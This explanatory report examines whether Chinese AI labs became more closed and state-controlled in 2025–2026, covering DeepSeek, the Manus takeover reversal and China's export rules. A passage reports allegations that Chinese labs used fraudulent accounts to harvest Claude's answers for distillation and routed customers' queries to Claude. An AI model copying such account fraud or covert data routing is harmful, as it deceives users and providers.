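# Signs of closure and tighter state control at Chinese AI labs, 2025–2026

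## What closure and state control mean, and why the question arose

Chinese AI laboratories are best known abroad for publishing their models. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a capable reasoning model for anyone to download in January 2025, and Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released many more. By July 2026 Chinese laboratories supplied nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models, according to *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, an article in the newsletter Transpacifica by Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford. Over the same period, reporters described travel limits on AI staff, the authorities undid a foreign takeover, and some companies did not release their best models for download. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on model weights. These events raised the question of whether Chinese laboratories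 are becoming closed and whether the state is tightening its control over them.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, recalls that observers began to predict a forced closure in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, but that the open releases continued. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that open source should be encouraged, and in his next point called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them, although some listeners took the first remark as settled policy. After the October proposal, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued similarly in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is allowing open releases for now while making clear that it can stop them.

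### Open weights and closed models

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which hold what the model has learned. Running the model means doing arithmetic with these numbers. A company that publishes the file has released an open-weight model, which others can download, modify and run on their own machines. The definition in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) allows the training data and development process to stay private. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points out that some licences also limit what a user may change or redistribute.

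A closed model's weights never leave the company. Users reach the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets them send requests to a model on the provider's servers. The provider can therefore monitor use, refuse a customer, change the model overnight or switch it off. It has no such control over people who run downloaded weights, but they need the hardware, and Webster estimates that running the largest models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. In practice, the heavy users of a large open model are often cloud providers and companies.

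A company can delete the original files of a model it has published, but copies remain on other servers and in other countries. Transpacifica therefore expects a withdrawal to have no practical effect, though companies might still take files down as a matter of formal compliance. A government that wants to limit open weights has to act before publication, by having the company hold the model back or train it further so that the public version does less. Old weights also lose their value as better models appear, so a laboratory can close by keeping its next flagship (its most capable model at the time) to itself, without withdrawing earlier models.

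### Closure, securitization and centralization

Writers on Chinese AI often run together three developments that can happen separately.

Closure is a move from publishing model weights and methods to withholding them, whether the company or the state makes the decision. A company has closed if it used to publish its flagship model but now offers the new one only through an API, even if it still publishes smaller models. From outside, a commercial choice looks much like a state order. When Alibaba kept its top model proprietary in the spring of 2026, Webster and others wondered whether other companies would follow. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI then published new models, which suggested to Webster that Alibaba had acted for business reasons.

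Securitization means that the state treats AI staff, firms and models as national-security assets and controls them accordingly. For example, an engineer at a private laboratory might need official permission for a holiday abroad. Securitization is compatible with open publication, because the weights of a finished model do not contain the know-how for building the next one. That know-how is mostly in the heads of the people who built the model, so a government could rationally keep them in the country while letting their laboratory publish the weights.

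Centralization means merging laboratories, staff or computing power under state direction, for example by ordering several rival companies to move their chips into one national data center. This is a much larger step than the other two. American chip designers still compete with one another under strict export controls, and Chinese AI companies could likewise remain competitors under tighter state control. A travel ban or a withheld model is therefore weak evidence of centralization. Pooled chips or merged research teams would be stronger evidence.

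### The China storyline of *AI 2027*

The best-known picture of a centralized Chinese AI effort comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast published on 3 April that tells the near future of AI as a story in dated chapters. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, a fictional company called "OpenBrain" leads AI development in the United States, and another called "DeepCent" leads in China. A note lists DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the real companies with strong projects at the time.

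In the scenario, chip controls and a lack of government support have left China short of computing power by mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, commits to AI and starts to nationalize Chinese AI research. The first step is a mechanism for sharing information between companies, which are still finishing their own work. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing up tasks, and over about a year the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent. The state also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data center and secure housing to which the researchers will eventually move. The state sends over 80% of new chips there from the start.

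In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal the weights of the best model at OpenBrain, an American lab, in February 2027. The United States responds with cyberattacks, which do little serious damage because the Centralized Development Zone that houses the Chinese lab DeepCent has cut its outside connections. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain but progressing at half its pace, mainly because it has less computing power.

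| Date in the scenario | China's share of the world's AI computing power | Part of China's computing power working for DeepCent | Part of China's computing power inside the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | about 12% | almost 50% | no figure; the zone is new |
| February 2027 | no figure | no figure | 40% |
| August 2027 | 10% | "almost all" | 60% |

The entry for August 2027 gives two different figures for DeepCent's share of China's computing power. The main text puts it at "almost all", while a note gives 60% inside the zone and 15% outside it, or 75% in total. Either would be a far greater concentration than a ministry achieves by licensing exports.

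Kokotajlo and colleagues offered this storyline as a best guess, called much of it guesswork, and warned that their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026. The start of nationalization and the first pooling of chips fall in the earlier period, about which they were more confident, so events have already begun to test those predictions. In the terms above, the storyline mainly forecasts centralization, accompanied by heavy securitization.

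### The state bodies involved

No single agency runs AI policy in China. The ones that matter for the cases are these:

- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls. It has updated the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export regularly since 2001, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, leads security reviews of foreign investment.
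- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and generative AI services.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology directs research policy and wrote the October 2026 proposal jointly with MOFCOM.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the telecommunications, electronics and software industries.
- The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, issues passports; the Ministry of State Security handles counter-espionage.

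### Controls that existed before 2025

Several of the instruments used in the recent cases are old. Chinese law has long sorted technology into what companies may export freely, what they may export under license and what they may not export at all, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Algorithms have been on the export catalogue since 2020, when Beijing added them after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The addition gave the government a say in a private company's foreign sale five years before any of the recent cases.

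For generative AI, the main control has been registration with the CAC. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Regulators are concerned with what chatbots tell people in China, and the duty applies to offering a service there, not to publishing weights for developers abroad. This helps explain how strict censorship and generous open releases coexisted for years. Webster notes, however, that Chinese models carry some political discipline in the weights themselves.

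Controls on travel are older and reach many more people. The first national rule on officials' private trips dates from 1999 and was meant to stop them fleeing with embezzled money. South China Morning Post's *China's expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers* (2024) traces how the curbs grew. In 2014, during Xi's anti-corruption campaign, the curbs expanded to key state financial institutions and the heads of state-owned companies and universities. By 2024 they applied to almost all civil servants and most employees of state-owned enterprises. Employers lock passports away, and employees apply to "borrow" them, giving details of the whole trip. One official could not get permission to attend her son's graduation at Oxford because there was no precedent for approving such a request. The Communist Party's 99 million members need prior approval even to apply for a private passport,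 according to Radio Free Asia's *Is China taking away people's passports?*

China's controls on foreign travel covered scientists well before language models became a concern. 浙江财经大学 (Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics) holds the passports of senior technical staff and of staff picked for government talent programs. A rule at 上海交通大学医学院 (2019), the medical school of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, covers the heads of secret research projects. It cites as its basis a 2003 national regulation and a 2015 notice from the Party's personnel department and the police. At the state mapping institute, 中国测绘科学研究院 (2019), the heads of companies that the institute controls must register with the exit police. Registered staff there are in principle allowed one private trip abroad a year, and those who handle core secrets are generally allowed none.

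The government can also use exit bans to keep people outside the state sector from leaving China. The exit and entry law lets the authorities stop any citizen who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2025). The rights group Safeguard Defenders estimated that tens of thousands of Chinese nationals were under such bans at any one time. Hong Kong Free Press' *China steps up use of exit bans under Xi Jinping* (2023) reports, from the same research, that many learn of a ban only at the border.

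A laboratory that collects its engineers' passports would be using a familiar method. A private company doing this would be new, as would the reason, if the reason is AI. But Human Rights Watch found that passport collection had already spread from high officials to junior staff at schools and hospitals, so some extension to AI companies might be part of that general tightening more than of any plan for AI.

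### How good the evidence is

Official text is the best evidence of what a rule requires, though readers still have to separate binding rules from proposals. Under the October 2026 announcement, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, but the new bans and license requirements are only a draft. Official text is a poorer guide to motive. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a MOFCOM spokesperson says the ministry wants to prevent misuse and encourage open source. That statement establishes the government's public position but is weak evidence of its private reasons.

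A company's own actions come next. Anyone can check whether a file is on a download site, so these actions are seldom in doubt, but it can be unclear who decided on them, as with Alibaba in the spring of 2026.

Press reports rank below these. Several together are strong evidence if each newsroom found its own sources, but a dozen articles repeating one news agency's story count as one report. A single report citing unnamed people is the weakest grade of evidence, though on Chinese policy it is often the earliest and sometimes the only evidence, because government agencies do not announce an exit ban or a private warning to a company.

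A Reuters story, which ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* dates to 7 July 2026, is a fair example of that last grade. Citing three people familiar with the discussions, Reuters reported that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. Two of the three said that the scope was still open and that any limits might cover only future models. It was unclear whether the limits would ever come into force. Transpacifica judged the story plausible as a first step but "not at all conclusive". Three months later MOFCOM published its draft, which makes the July account much more credible about the ministry's involvement and the subject of the talks. The account of what the companies heard in those meetings still depends on the same three people.

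## DeepSeek: staff restrictions and official attention since January 2025

DeepSeek was the first Chinese AI company reported to be holding its engineers' passports. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started with two university classmates, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). It was still small when its reasoning model, R1, made it famous in January 2025. The Decoder put its staff at about 130, with roughly 200 more at High-Flyer, so very few people knew how to build its models.

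### The meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium hosted by Premier Li Qiang, the state news agency Xinhua reported. On 17 February, he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with the heads of private companies, where Xi urged them to "show their talent" and to have confidence in China's model and market. A Reuters photograph in The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* shows a giant screen in a Beijing shopping complex playing footage of Liang and Tencent's Pony Ma at the meeting.

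These meetings certainly took place, because the state publicized them. They are evidence of official favor, though Liang shared it with many other executives, and the February meeting was about private enterprise in general. According to GZERO Media (2025), Xi also asked for a "sense of national duty" in developing technology, which a founder could take as praise or as an instruction. The Decoder noted that local governments had meanwhile begun to build DeepSeek's open models into their own systems.

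### Advice against travel to the United States

The first report of a restriction came on 28 February, eleven days after Xi's meeting. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the authorities were telling China's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The advice also covered American allies but allowed absolutely necessary trips. Executives who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met, according to the Reuters summary carried by 97.9 WEVE, an American radio station.

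In this case the state acted through local officials. GZERO Media reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek has its headquarters, had issued travel warnings but no formal ban. The accounts give no number of people affected. Taipei Times (2025) reported that officials feared travelers would reveal confidential information. They also feared that the United States might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as had happened to a Huawei executive in Canada during the first Trump administration, so the advice was partly meant to protect the people who received it. China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

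The report offers little evidence about DeepSeek itself. Liang had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February, which fits the advice, but Reuters' summary does not link his refusal to any order. Reuters does report that another founder, unnamed, canceled a trip to the US in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. If that is right, officials had already stopped at least one AI founder from traveling before R1 appeared.

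### Passports, investors and headhunters

In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, cited three anonymous sources in reporting that key DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. According to NDTV's summary, High-Flyer was holding their passports, especially those of research and development staff, so that they could not leave the country without approval. The Verge Today's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports* quoted the purpose as protecting "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets".

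The parent company, not the police, therefore held the passports. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether management or the government had imposed the limits, and that it was unclear how many employees they affected. The coverage includes no confirmation or denial from DeepSeek or High-Flyer.

Later articles were often less careful about whether the company or the government had acted. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* opens by saying that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, then says that High-Flyer took them. Both versions go back to The Information's three sources, so the article adds no evidence of a government order. In 2026, Bloomberg described travel approvals at other private AI companies. The Next Web's account of that reporting, *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, says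 that engineers were handing passports to their employers, sometimes under company policy and sometimes under government guidance, and that the line between the two was blurred in practice. This makes the original DeepSeek report more believable, but it does not show who gave the order at High-Flyer in 2025.

The Information also reported that the government now had a direct role in deciding who could invest in DeepSeek. Noqta, a technology site, adds that provincial authorities in Zhejiang reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting from the company. These two claims concern the state, not High-Flyer. They include no named official and no number of investors or headhunters, and Noqta is a weak source for the details.

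If the provincial office did screen investors, it may have done DeepSeek little harm, because Liang had already spent years refusing outside money.

### Pressure to use Huawei's chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three sources, reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek after R1 to replace Nvidia's processors with Huawei's Ascend chips. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. R2's release was delayed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Huawei's for inference, which means running the finished model.

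The pressure was evidently strong enough to delay DeepSeek. But the company could still return to American chips when the Chinese ones failed, which suggests that officials had strongly encouraged it to use Chinese chips but hadn't ordered it to, or that they cared more about getting a good model than about whose chips trained it.

DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, previewed in April 2026, to run on Huawei chips, according to a Reuters report carried by Emirates 24/7, *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026). The Hangzhou government's English-language site, EHangzhou, celebrated the release in *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026). The article also notes that DeepSeek had verified its method of spreading the model over many chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, which falls well short of training a model on Huawei chips alone. The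 American Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the optimization was for inference and "reportedly at Beijing's direction", and judged DeepSeek still extraordinarily dependent on American technology.

All of this resembles ordinary industrial policy, in which a government wants a famous customer for a domestic supplier. It differs from the centralization in *AI 2027*, where the state sends new chips to a single site, because in these accounts DeepSeek runs its own hardware and keeps its own research program.

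### State money in two funding rounds

In spring 2026, Liang began looking for outside investors. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the first check had come from the Chinese government, and named the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state chip fund known as the Big Fund, as lead investor. Quartz, summarizing Reuters, described talks with the national AI fund, whose main backer is the Big Fund, and called the Big Fund only a potential lead investor.

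The round closed in June on different terms. The national AI fund put in about 0.98 billion yuan, roughly 2% of the total, and Liang was the largest investor. The figures for both rounds come mainly from two Chinese press reports, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) and *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026).

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
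| Valuation afterwards | about 330 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang, about 20 billion; Tencent, about 10 billion; the battery maker CATL, about 5 billion | Tencent and CATL, about 10 billion each |
| Reported state money | national AI fund, about 0.98 billion | 27% of the round |
| Votes for new investors | none, except for the national AI fund | none |

In the first round, most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages and accept a five-year lock-up. The national AI fund was the only exception, according to *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, a Reuters story carried by Emirates 24/7. Reuters could not verify the terms, which The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round* adds, citing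 The Information and the Wall Street Journal, that the fund invested directly in DeepSeek. At the June valuation, the fund's money would have bought about 0.3% of the company. That stake is too small to outvote anyone, but a contract can attach special rights to a small stake, and the contract is not public.

State-owned companies invested more heavily in the second round. The investment arms of China Mobile and CITIC Securities each hold about 7.7% of the new partnership, and China Telecom holds about 2.9%. DeepSeek has not commented on the amounts, and the company register does not list them. However, the new partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, close to the roughly 17.1% that 105.5 billion yuan would buy at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The leaked totals, which appeared in October before the press noticed the registry change, are therefore probably about right.

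The state's 27% of this round amounts to less than 5% of DeepSeek and carries no votes. Some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the structure, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Those who joined had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information about the company. The Straits Times reported from registry filings that Liang's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%. He manages the new partnership through a company in which he holds 99%. The state would be unlikely to accept these terms if it were taking DeepSeek over.

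The investors' names do little to settle the 2025 claim about official screening. They are overwhelmingly Chinese, but this may be partly because of a US rule. Fortune notes that the United States has barred its investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025. 世界新聞網 mentions that prospective investors had to pass a review but doesn't make clear who conducted it. DeepSeek is preparing for a stock market listing in 2027, and its prospectus could provide better evidence by showing whether any state shareholder has special rights.

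### The data inquiry of September 2026

On 10 September 2026 the American company Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese laboratories of misusing its Claude models. It alleged that they had used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had sent their own customers' questions to Claude. DeepSeek allegedly passed on more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, some of them from people who believed they were using DeepSeek's model. According to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*, the sensitive material included details of a Chinese technology company's AI program and data connected to a municipal police system in China.

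If the allegation is true, Chinese police data went to an American company. Later that month, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reported that the regulator had sent officials to the firms' offices to interview senior executives and staff, and that it feared military, police and corporate information had reached the United States in breach of Chinese data law.

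Reports of the inquiry rest on one newsroom's unnamed sources. Stan (2026) wrote in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that neither company had commented publicly, that the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and that her outlet had not verified the story. An inquiry also does not prove the allegations made by Anthropic, a competitor with a commercial interest in stopping the copying.

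Stan's account helps explain the motive. The CAC summoned all seven laboratories, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples Anthropic had given. It did not focus on Alibaba, although Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to that company. A regulator worried about copying itself would probably have started with Alibaba, so the choice suggests that the concern was leaked data. Regulators in many countries would ask questions if a company had sent police records abroad. Nothing in the reports of the inquiry concerns the publication of weights.

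The Chinese government still supported DeepSeek abroad after the inquiry. Less than a month later, the United States banned DeepSeek from its government agencies' computer systems, and Beijing objected, according to China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026).

### Whom the restrictions served

The motive for the measures is unclear from the 2025 reports. Holding engineers' passports would help keep know-how in China by preventing them from taking jobs abroad, but they could still join a Chinese rival such as Alibaba, which has its headquarters in the same city as DeepSeek. The instruction to headhunters would protect DeepSeek from those rivals. A government that only wanted to keep know-how in China would have no reason to care which Chinese company employed the engineers, so the instruction looks like a favor to DeepSeek, unless the headhunters were working for foreign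 firms.

The company had its own reasons to hold on to its staff. According to Quartz, part of the money from the first funding round was to go on higher pay, which suggests that Liang worried about losing people whom a travel limit could not keep. A hedge fund also depends on trade secrets and might restrict travel on its own initiative. But the phrase "state secrets" in The Information's report suggests official involvement, because a company does not decide alone what counts as a state secret. The timing suggests it too, since officials in Zhejiang had reportedly warned AI leaders about travel only weeks before. Most likely, High-Flyer held the passports and officials at least approved. It is not known whether officials ordered it, and three anonymous sources from March 2025 are not enough to establish that.

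### Open weights under official attention

DeepSeek kept publishing its models during this period. In December 2025, about nine months after the passport report, it released V3.2 with open weights. DeepSeek itself ranked the model slightly behind those of the top American developers, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. V4 followed in April 2026. In October, a week after China began requiring registration for AI exports, state media reported that DeepSeek had completed its registration for open-source release and licensing abroad, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026).

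Officials may have seen DeepSeek's engineers as a security concern and wanted to keep them in China, but they did not apply the same caution to its finished models, which stayed open. That may not last. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found that government support had played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open-weight models, and warned that this support was not guaranteed to continue.

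The first formal sign that DeepSeek might withhold a model came from the company. On the evening of 3 December 2026 it posted a summary of its policy on systemic risk on its website, and by the next day the document had gone. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the news site Guancha, describes the contents from copies that users had saved. DeepSeek begins by restating its commitment to open weights. It then undertakes to test every model meant for download without the safeguards that run on its own servers, since people who download the weights will not have them. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area DeepSeek assigns one of three levels:

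- L1: the model performs below the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after a routine evaluation.
- L2: the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but remains below the frontier. DeepSeek must first analyze how close the model comes to a set of red lines.
- L3: the model matches or beats the frontier reference model. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis shows a sufficient, documented margin of safety.

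TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) described the policy as a set of conditions on future releases. This was a considerable change, since according to Transformer, DeepSeek did not appear to have tested V3.2 for safety before releasing it a year earlier. The red lines follow a framework by the consultancy Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, but Guancha mentions no government order and gives no reason for the page's removal. DeepSeek may have reconsidered after developers took the policy as the end of its open releases, or an official may have asked for the page to be taken down.

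The levels depend on what other laboratories have built. When a rival publishes a stronger open model, the threshold for L1 rises, and DeepSeek can release more with only a routine check. L3 applies once DeepSeek has caught up with the frontier in one of the dangerous areas. Under such a policy, the company could keep its best model closed because the model had become capable enough, without any instruction from the state.

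## Manus: a foreign takeover undone and limits on foreign money

It is still unclear who ordered the limits on DeepSeek's staff. There is less doubt about Manus, because the state published its decision and the companies carried it out in public. Manus is an AI agent, a program that completes a multi-step task, such as sorting job applications or booking a trip, from a single instruction. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company behind Manus. Four months later, a Chinese regulator ordered the parties to cancel the purchase.

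### The move to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company that made Manus, in 2022, and it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After Manus launched in March 2025, some Chinese media called it the second DeepSeek, though DeepSeek trains and publishes its own models and Manus was a closed product that ran on American ones. Butterfly Effect built the software that plans a task and divides it among those models. The American models were not available in China, so the company looked for customers abroad.

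In April 2025 Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led an investment of about $75 million in Butterfly Effect. The US Treasury began examining whether the investment fell under new American rules on funding Chinese AI. Over the next few months, Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters to Singapore. It relocated about 40 core technical staff and laid off the rest of its roughly 120 employees in China. It also blocked users in mainland China and shelved a Chinese version of Manus planned with Alibaba. According to The Wall Street Journal, Washington then largely lost interest in the investment. The move had eased the company's problem with American regulators but gave Chinese regulators a reason to look at it more closely.

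Meta announced its acquisition of Manus on 29 December 2025. The companies did not publish the final terms, but Reuters put the price at about $2 billion, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026).

### The review and the reported exit bans

MOFCOM announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess and investigate the deal, according to a headline listed in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). The ministry wanted to know whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfer and foreign investment. China's regulations on technology imports and exports define a technology export as any transfer of technology out of the country through trade, investment or technical cooperation. The definition includes trade secrets and technical services, so a company can export technology without selling a patent or shipping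 a product.

The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the NDRC and the antitrust authority were involved alongside MOFCOM. It also reports that in March the authorities restricted two of the co-founders from leaving China. They had moved to Singapore the year before, so they must have been back in China when the restriction took effect.

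The evidence for these exit bans is good but unofficial. The New York Times and The Washington Post covered the authorities' action against Manus executives in March. On 26 March, a foreign ministry spokesperson said he was not aware of any ban but did not deny one. In October, the news agency AFP still wrote that Beijing had reportedly imposed the restriction. Both men could travel again by September, since they appeared at a product launch in Singapore that month, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026), an AFP story.

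An exit ban is harsher than the travel approvals reported at other AI companies because it applies to a named person and the border police enforce it. The exit and entry law already allowed such bans, and new State Council rules under that law took effect on 15 September 2026. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese center that advises companies on export controls, cites the reported ban on Manus's chief executive in its note on these rules. It interprets the rules as a clear legal basis for stopping someone from leaving the country if they may endanger national security, even if they have broken no specific export rule.

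### The order of 27 April

On 27 April 2026, the NDRC announced that its security review office had prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to cancel it, according to state broadcaster CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026). The statement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The NDRC gave no further public explanation. Meta said the deal had complied with the law and it expected "an appropriate resolution".

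The office acted under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment (2020), which took effect in January 2021. The parties to a deal must file with the office before investing if the deal gives a foreign investor control of a company in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important information technology and internet services. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, explains the procedure in *The Meta-Manus deal*. A review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the last can be extended. The office can then clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If it prohibits the deal, it can make the parties restore the position they were in before. The order came less than 16 weeks after MOFCOM's announcement, well within the 21 weeks that the three stages allow.

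Morgan Lewis's *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes the order as the first publicly confirmed use of the mechanism to unwind a cross-border AI deal. The order was especially drastic because, by most accounts, the deal had already closed. The office may have blocked earlier AI deals without announcing it.

### How China claimed authority over a company in Singapore

The Measures apply to foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" within China. Meta was buying a company headquartered in Singapore, but the original Beijing company was still on the Chinese register. That would have given regulators a formal link if the foreign group still controlled the Beijing company. The NDRC did not say whether it relied on that link.

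Zhou thinks the regulators based their decision on the substance of the business rather than its corporate structure. Engineers in China had developed much of the agent's software, the founding team came from China, and the company had built up data there. If the software included technology on the export catalogue, its makers needed permission to transfer it to a foreign buyer, wherever they had registered the parent company. By the same reasoning, the company may have made an unlicensed export in mid-2025, half a year before Meta announced the deal, when the 40 engineers moved to Singapore with their know-how. Zhou's account fits the facts, but it is a lawyer's inference, since the regulators gave no reasons for their order.

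Some press accounts suggest China had a simpler basis for reviewing the deal. International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing The New York Times, places Manus's development teams in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the acquisition. If that were right, Meta would have been buying a business that still operated largely in China, and the review would have been much less unusual. But Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with no obvious reason to play down Manus's Chinese ties, reports that the company had moved its operations to Singapore and stopped its services in China.

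The legal argument had little force outside China. Singapore's government said in July that the affair had not broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to another headline listed in Caixin. But China had leverage over two founders, who reportedly could not leave the country, and over early investors with large businesses there, such as Tencent. That leverage probably did more than the wording of the Measures to make Meta and Manus comply.

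### What unwinding meant in practice

The separation took about four months. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta announced the purchase. The company attributed this to regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions", according to the Reuters story *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Users could back up their data first and restore it afterwards.

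On 1 September Manus resumed business as an independent company under its three founders. Caixin, citing market sources, reported that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and other earlier shareholders had bought it back from Meta for $2 billion. If so, Meta recovered roughly what it had paid. The buyers Caixin names are private investors, and the state is not reported to have taken a stake, so this was not a nationalization.

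The order could not reverse everything. Meta had already built some of the technology into its own products, and deleting user data does not remove what its engineers learned from months of working with the Manus team. According to The Decoder, a person briefed on the regulator's thinking told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to unwind. That person saw the order mostly as a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a summit between Xi and Donald Trump.

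The company stayed in Singapore after the reversal and kept selling to customers abroad. In September it was also hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market and working with Chinese model developers, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* (2026). On 8 October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Earlier press reports had put its value at $4 billion, twice the price in the Meta deal.

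### Reported limits on American investment

The NDRC's order applied to one company, but reports from the same spring described wider limits on American money. International Business Times UK, citing a report by Investing, wrote that Beijing now required government approval for American investment in major AI companies, and named Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the NDRC said in April it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, particularly American investment.

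These accounts agree on the direction, but the approval requirement comes from a press report, not a published rule. The reported requirement singles out American capital and names three firms, which fits poorly with the official position. Global Times cites unnamed analysts who say the reviews target no particular country or company.

A related change, which reaches well beyond AI, affects how founders and investors cash in their shares. Many Chinese technology companies have used a "red chip" structure, in which an offshore holding company owns the Chinese business and sells shares in Hong Kong. Foreign investors like it because they can hold and sell the offshore shares more easily. According to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*, China's securities regulator has been tightening the use of these structures, which is starting to affect how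 investors plan their exits.

### The June 2026 rules on overseas deals

The State Council published its Regulation on Outbound Investment on 1 June 2026, and it took effect a month later. Outbound investment means investment by people or companies in China in businesses and assets abroad. Unlike the reported limits on American capital, this is binding law with a public text. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) calls it the country's first dedicated regulation of outbound investment at this level. Four parts matter most for AI startups:

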